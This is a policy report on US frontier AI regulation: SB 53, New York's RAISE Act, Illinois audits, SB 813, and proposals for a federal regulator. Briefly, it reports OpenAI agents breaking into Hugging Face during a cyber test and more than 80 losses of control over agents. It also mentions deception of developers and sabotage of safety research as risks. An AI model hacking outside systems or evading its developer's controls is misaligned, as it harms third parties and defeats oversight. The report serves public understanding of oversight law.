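Developers report incidents to the same office. The law counts four kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1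 billion in property damage.

Finally, the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework. This ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

### When a federal rule can replace the state's

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules on reporting incidents. The federal text must be at least roughly as strict as those rules and must be intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any report to California. A developer that chooses to follow the federal text instead must declare this to the office. If it then fails to comply with that text, it violates California law and the state can still act. The office must withdraw the designation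 if the federal text no longer qualifies.

OpenAI had asked for much more in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, which proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A developer that signed the code could then have avoided California's duty to publish a framework, although the code requires much less publication. Legislators accepted a narrower version, in which only federal rules could replace the state's, and only for incident reports. They imposed this change on OpenAI's proposal in a law that otherwise adopts the developers' frameworks in outline.

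### A framework that its author can rewrite

A large developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's consent, even to weaken the framework. The 30 days may allow a developer to relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the change afterwards, although its report on the model could not mislead the public about which rule it had applied. Changing a rule does not excuse a breach that happened before the change.

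Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, shows how much a framework can change. It dropped the 2023 pledge to pause when safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead of fixed commitments.

If this policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could still have lawfully revised it to drop its best-known safety promise. The Attorney General could have checked that Anthropic published its reasons in time, which it did, but could not have objected to the reasons themselves or forced the company to keep the promise.

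Anthropic was probably bound by its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had published the compliance framework separately in December 2025 for SB 53 and similar laws, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Under that arrangement, the fines for a developer that breaks its own framework apply to breaches of the compliance framework. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework.

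A company with two documents can put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them is not an offence. This has some value, because a company that could be fined for breaking any promise would promise less. But readers may mistake the voluntary policy for a legal commitment. Separating the documents also may not protect the company from liability. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a lawyer could argue that a voluntary policy fits this definition. And if a company publicly claims to follow its voluntary policy but doesn't, it may be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids whether or not the policy counts as a framework.

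### The first alleged breach

The law took effect in January 2026, and the first prominent accusation of a violation came within weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "high" cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

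OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

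Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled what the wording meant before the release, and that an earlier, less capable model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

It isn't clear who was right, but the dispute exposes a weakness in the law. If a company's reading of its own ambiguous text prevails, the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A court could remove that incentive by reading ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts, but no such case has reached a court yet. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

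### The Attorney General's lawsuit

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Under the law's definitions, only the clause on deception could have applied, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That clause has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it may not have protected OpenAI, because the agents were taking a cyber test, which is not obviously a test of that kind. The state would also have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

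By August, OpenAI was asking California to toughen the law. In the model's terms, OpenAI may have come to prefer a stricter rule, or it may have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to influence them; the request alone doesn't show which.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents at the company, while his department continued to monitor the whole industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards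 and monitoring.

Bonta relied on older, more general law. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to sue over breaches of other statutes. Neither claim is a direct action for penalties under SB 53, and as of early December 2026 Bonta had apparently announced no such action against any developer.

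Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation per incident against each of the two named defendants, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could affect how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which a fine would not do directly.

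In 2024, Anthropic worried that SB 1047 would let the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm had occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill, and two years later the Attorney General is seeking a similar order under laws that already existed when he vetoed it. Without a special AI law, AI developers in California were therefore still subject to general legal duties, but nobody could predict how those duties would apply to AI. This is close to the uncertain legal environment that OpenAI had feared SB 1047 would create.

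OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) on 12 November, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the defendants' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, so private groups have to use another law to act against a developer.

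### Who checks that a company follows its framework

SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to verify that it follows its framework. A developer has to say how it uses third parties, but it may use them very little. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't check them. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined figures once a year. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law would fall short even with perfect enforcement, because it ignores disinformation, discrimination and the systems that governments use to score people.

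The law's defenders can answer that it imposes fines for false statements and makes them more likely to be detected, because it protects employees who report dangers and lets outsiders compare a published framework with what the company did. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex supports them, because the Midas Project based it on OpenAI's framework and safety report. Anthropic's 2024 argument also has some force, because auditors need agreed standards, and if those standards are poor, a company can pass an audit without being safe.

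In the dispute over that model, outsiders found a possible contradiction between two public documents. They could not tell whether it was real, because the answer depended on internal tests and expert judgments that only OpenAI had seen. An auditor with access could have examined that evidence before the release, which is one reason state laws of 2026 turned to outside audits.

The Attorney General can demand internal evidence, but getting it is slow when a company resists. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still does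 not know the full extent of the incidents, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect.

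## New York, Illinois and California's laws of 2026: alignment and outside audits

Within ten months of the signing of SB 53, New York and Illinois enacted laws based largely on its text. Illinois also added the independent audit requirement that California's legislators had taken out. In September 2026, California enacted two laws about the auditors.

### How New York's bill came to resemble California's law

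New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's was still working on SB 53. The RAISE Act's most demanding clause banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York governors, unlike Newsom when SB 1047 reached him, can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. On the earlier scale of strictness, a governor who wants a rule at 4 and receives a bill at 7 can use chapter amendments to get close to 4 within months. Newsom had to sign at 7 or wait a year for another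 bill. New York's legislators had a reason to agree to changes because a veto would have left them with no rule.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing power | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
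| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for some events that only show an increased risk | Within 72 hours, for the kinds of incident listed in SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Supervising office | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |

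Hochul asked for the changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the ban on dangerous releases, because there is no agreed test for when a frontier model's risk becomes unreasonable. But legislators could have defined unreasonable risk instead of deleting the ban. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, California's wording replaced much of the original. That wording is no more specific about how safe a model must be, since it lets each developer set its own thresholds.

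It is less clear how far companies influenced her. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited its work with legislators in California and New York as proof that it supports safety frameworks and penalties. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, so this claim is poor evidence of what it had asked for in either state.

Some amendments broadened the RAISE Act. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that legislators removed a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The amended act also sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as SB 53 does.

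New York kept the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days for most incidents. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so developers can't wait for an internal investigation to finish before reporting. But the deadline now covers fewer events. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas under the passed version it could count without any victims if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, would probably fall outside New York's as well.

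According to Gluck, New York's enforcement powers are stronger than California's in two respects. Fines for repeated violations can be three times as high as California's, and the attorney general can ask a court for an order as well as a fine. In his suit against OpenAI, California's attorney general had to seek such an order under older laws. However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection like SB 53's.

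The new office may be New York's most important addition. Under SB 53, a California department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, whereas New York's office can write rules itself. According to Davis Polk, the office can also approve federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* notes that the Department of Financial Services has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. If Hochul's concern was specificity, the office could provide it through its rules, though not in the act itself.

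*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The developer must identify its main owners, give three contacts, renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Operating without a statement costs $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), said registration would start in November 2026. The office had apparently issued no final rules by early December, so developers were registering without knowing what else it would require.

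### The rival bills in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic started on opposite sides. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

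SB 3444 would have protected developers from negligence suits only when a disaster was large enough. Suppose that a developer publishes its protocol and then carelessly leaves out a safeguard, and its model helps a group build a weapon. If the weapon kills 90 people and does little other damage, their families can sue the developer for negligence. If it kills 200, the bill would have required the families to prove recklessness or intent.

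Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies are typically liable for harm from highly dangerous activities even when they are not at fault, so the bill set a very low standard for developers. OpenAI defended it as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. A cap on damages or a public compensation fund could be justified on the grounds that no company can pay for harm on this scale and that the threat of bankruptcy might keep useful models off the market, but SB 3444 offered victims neither.

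According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or reached a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed much the same to Newsom in August 2025. Such an agreement would have replaced state duties in California, and in Illinois it would also have protected the developer from lawsuits.

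Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* lists the bill's referral to a committee on 18 February as the last action.

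The bill that became law, SB 315, had existed since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech" and seems to have been a placeholder. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed four amendments to it between 11 and 21 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May. Another AI bill went back under the same rule that day, which suggests that SB 3444 had missed a deadline. Cunningham then became a co-sponsor of SB 315.

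OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly endorsed SB 315 by then, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This is probably the main reason it won so easily. The bill left out the two provisions that had divided the companies, the liability shield and the liability for harm to children, and expressly preserved everyone's rights under existing law. Most of the rest combined SB 53's framework duties with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and higher penalties for repeated violations.

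OpenAI had its own reason to accept this text. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the three similar state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". Experts had predicted to Munis that OpenAI's proposed liability shield would fail. A company that expects such a defeat gains more from a third state with nearly the same rules than from holding out. The legislature refused OpenAI's proposal on liability but adopted the developers' frameworks in outline, as California had.

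Representative Daniel Didech, who took charge of SB 315 in the House, had proposed a yearly audit more than a year earlier in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). He also introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, which provides for third-party audits of large developers and shares its title and much of its wording with SB 3261. SB 3261, which Anthropic backed, may therefore have included audits too.

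### What an Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification.

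Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework starts on the same date, so the first auditors will examine frameworks that have only just become binding in Illinois.

An auditor has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send the state government summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. But the act sets no level of acceptable risk. If a framework says a model needs extra safeguards only once it can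 design a new pathogen without help, the auditor checks that the company applied this threshold, but doesn't have to judge whether it is too high. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit doesn't cover it.

Under the act, the company chooses its auditor without state involvement, and the auditor needs no license. An auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may forbid copies or notes.

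Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company's redactions still apply. The attorney general may therefore learn that an auditor found a material deviation but be unable to read exactly what it was.

The act sets no penalty for an unfavorable audit report. A company faces a fine if it breaks its framework, makes a misleading statement or has no audit, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. An auditor's finding that the company broke its framework would be useful evidence, but the state would still have to prove the breach. Nothing in the act requires the company to take a model off the market while it corrects the problem.

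The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company that expects a very damaging report could decide that paying the fine is cheaper than being audited, although its refusal would attract attention from the attorney general, investors and the press.

The audit requirement also prevents developers from satisfying the Illinois law by following a weaker federal one. As in California, a developer may comply by following a federal text that the state has approved, but Illinois can approve only a text that requires comparable independent audits.

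### From certification to evidence in California

California's SB 813 began as a plan to let private bodies certify AI models. Under the early 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. These organizations would have written safety standards and certified developers who met them. Certified developers could have gained a legal presumption that protected them in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

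The idea resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but with a private certifier that competes for customers. If certificates from a strict certifier and a lenient one give the same protection in court, a developer has a reason to choose the lenient one. The state could end a lenient certifier's designation, but only after noticing the problem.

By January 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten the bill around a state commission. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) still listed Fathom, the group behind the original idea, as the bill's source. Legislators kept changing the bill until the end of August.

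| Version of SB 813 | Who would assess a developer | Who would set the safety standard | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Private certifying organizations | The same organizations | Certification could create a presumption in the developer's favour |
| June 2026 | Auditors and "independent verification organizations" | A seven-member state commission, at two levels of strictness | No protection |
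| July 2026, after committee amendments | The same | The same | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed, September 2026 | Verification organizations, if the developer wants one | No state body; each organization proposes its own metrics and methods | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers no immunity and no legal presumption in their favor. If a model harms someone, the court may consider the fact that the developer had an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The audit could also hurt the developer, for instance if the developer ignored the auditor's warning about the flaw that later caused the harm. Failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

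The signed law also omits the commission, although Gizmodo reported after the signing that the law creates one. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued in the summer that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly committee suggested working groups as one remedy. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for verification organizations and procedures for removing those that fall short.

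AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813 on 9 September, covers auditors more broadly. It creates a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws. TechNet, a trade association, opposed SB 813 in July because states such as Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes, so companies would face conflicting ideas of best practice.

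Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, and SB 813 states this explicitly. California has therefore prepared for a profession of AI auditors, but its frontier law still does not require audits.

### Whether auditors can make up for self-written rules

An audit like the one in Illinois makes developers more likely to keep their promises, but may also lead them to make weaker ones. Suppose a company promises outside tests for every new model and then skips one. If outsiders have a one in five chance of finding out, the company's expected fine is at most $200,000, a fifth of the $1 million maximum. If an auditor raises that chance to four in five, the expected fine is at most $800,000. The company then has more reason to keep the promise, but also more reason to delete it, which Illinois and California allow at any time. A rival that promised only to "consider" outside tests would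 pass its audit whether or not it ran them.

The published reports could partly offset this effect. An auditor has to describe deviations and the company's reasons for them, so readers would learn more than from the framework alone. The reports would help most where a framework is demanding but unclear, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and least where it is clear and undemanding.

Anthropic has proposed a more ambitious check. In 2024 it wanted governments, industry and academics to experiment with outside testing before deciding on standards. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, with power to block a release. Under the plan Anthropic published alongside an essay by Amodei, an evaluator would examine a developer's most capable models and publicly state whether it disagreed with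 the developer's estimate of the risk. The evaluator could criticise a threshold that an Illinois auditor would only apply.

An evaluator also needs some basis for calling a threshold too high. Without a common standard, a developer that receives a bad review can dismiss it as one expert's opinion and look for a more lenient expert the next year. The June version of SB 813 would have provided an "advanced safety standard" covering whether the remaining risk was appropriate to a system's purpose and possible harms, but legislators dropped it along with the commission. The recommendations Newsom unveiled in November would revive the idea in some form by having the state set baseline standards.

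Supporters of private auditors answer that a fixed state standard could be worse. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the commission, warned that technical requirements written into a statute may become obsolete before anyone applies them. That is a good reason to keep the details out of the statute and let a body update them, but it doesn't justify going without a common standard, which the alliance itself wanted.

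Independence is a separate problem, since the company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still hesitate to write a harsh report. Its ban on financial interests may not help much if a court reads it as covering shares but not, say, a consulting contract. SB 813 goes further by requiring the state to consider whether a verification organization depends on the company it assesses, and whether to remove one whose conflicts impair its judgment. Few people consider financial audits worthless because public companies choose and pay their accountants, but those accountants work under detailed standards and can lose their licence. Illinois provides neither safeguard for AI auditors. Anthropic suggested paying evaluators with government or pooled industry money so that none depended on a single developer.

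The trade groups' most practical objection was that there are hardly any auditors. In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the field "virtually non-existent", without settled procedures, professional rules or enough resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee partly agreed, and suggested that the lack of established procedures and rules was why California had repeatedly dropped audit requirements from its bills, including SB 53.

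A firm audit requirement may be the quickest way to create auditors, because few people will train for a profession without clients. Illinois allowed almost eighteen months between the signing of its law and the first audits, and few companies are large enough to need one. But those companies may compete for the same small group of specialists, who will also be needed for the external audits in the White House Accord. The EU's code of practice excuses a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer in that position would have to hire an auditor with doubtful qualifications or break the law. California's criteria may come too late to help the developer choose, because they are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins.

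## The United States federal government: industry proposals and the answers of 2026

While the states were writing laws on frontier models, Congress passed none. In June and July 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all asked for national regulation, each proposing a different kind of regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that all three wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before public release. Since then the Trump administration has reviewed models in private, forced two of them offline for a few weeks and collected voluntary promises, but has apparently set up none of the regulators the companies described.

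### Three designs for a regulator

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, was the first proposal to appear. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, including a yearly audit. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside NIST, to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

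OpenAI added that the law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm. Less than two weeks earlier, the liability shield it had backed in Illinois had stalled.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that most of what this plan needs, including thresholds and organisations to do the assessments, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to create much of it. That is true, although a company could hardly create a public testing body by itself.

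Amodei published his essay on 10 June. According to The Decoder, he wants an agency that can block or withdraw an AI model that poses an unacceptable risk. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires aircraft to pass technical inspections before they are sold.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation, had already described what a close copy of the FAA's procedure would involve. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer would then run the experiments and could release the model only if the regulator accepted the results.

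Amodei's company, Anthropic, proposed looser rules that would not require permission to train a model or prior approval of each release (Anthropic, 2026). A developer would engage an independent evaluator to review its risk reports and publish the review. An agency could step in if the required reports were missing; if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access; or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

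Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter version. Amodei's position, as Axios summarizes it, is firmer than his company's text: he wants an agency that can block a release immediately "from Day 1". One of the proposed safeguards would require the agency to sue for every remedy, as in the draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under this second safeguard, if an evaluator found a model acceptably safe but officials with classified intelligence disagreed, the officials could not stop the release without identifying a procedural fault.

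A lenient evaluator would then be very valuable to a developer. To address this, Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers.

Hassabis proposed the third design on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It was a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire scarce specialists and buy a lot of computing power. The body would use scores on a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for cyber, biological and other severe risks.

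At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would initially help design the tests, but Hassabis wants the body to develop its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

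| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus outside auditors and assessors | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI, and developers hire their auditors | Government or pooled industry money, if possible | Mostly industry |
| Who decides on a release | The developer | The developer, unless an agency or court intervenes | The developer at first, and later the standards body's tests |
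| Who can refuse a release | Nobody | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Nobody at first, and later the standards body |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks | Congress overrides them only narrowly, and only with an equally strong law | No position |

Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify companies and countries, and could block those that did not comply from accessing frontier models.

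All three American companies already have the lawyers and security teams that such schemes require, while most smaller competitors do not. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that the dispute is about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. The companies answer that their rules would cover only the few developers at the frontier. That would spare a start-up while it remained behind the frontier, but it would face the full burden just as it began to compete with the companies that helped write the tests.

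### How FINRA gets its rules approved

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules before they take effect, under section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

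When FINRA files a proposed rule, the SEC normally publishes it for comment within 15 days. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 with an extension, the SEC must approve the rule, disapprove it or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC must approve any rule that is consistent with the Act, even if its officials would have written a different one. A few kinds of filing, such as fee changes, take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

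FINRA often amends a filing after reading the comments, or withdraws it and tries again. In 2022 it proposed letting brokerages inspect supervisors' home offices less often than ordinary offices. It withdrew the proposal in March 2023 and filed a revised one, which the SEC approved that November. A count of approvals and disapprovals would include this as a success for FINRA but miss the changes it made. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, so the procedure allows every outcome from adoption to imposed modification.

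Parts of this arrangement would be hard to reproduce for AI without a new law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, whereas a developer could ignore the standards body that Hassabis describes until testing became mandatory. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that if compliance is voluntary, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The SEC judges each FINRA rule against a statute, but no federal statute yet specifies how safe a frontier model must be.

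The last difficulty is speed, because Hassabis wants the standards body to update its tests about every three months. If a supervisor took the full 240 days to decide on a contested update, two more would fall due in the meantime. The body would need something like FINRA's immediately effective filings for its tests, with full review only for larger changes such as a new category of risk.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already working on a similar plan. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that he had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The AI industry would help set its standards, as would Wall Street, which was worried about cyberattacks. The president's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

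The SEC is one of at least three federal agencies that oversee self-regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures brokers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees one for the reliability of the electricity grid. Fortune (2026) was therefore not quite right to suggest, as a legal reason for choosing the SEC, that it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. Congress could put an AI body under an agency with more technical knowledge.

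### The executive order and the suspension of Anthropic's models

On 2 June, the date on OpenAI's blueprint, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. This framework lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

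The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials had considered a longer review period, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued it would slow product releases. The companies apparently got the period shortened before the president signed the order.

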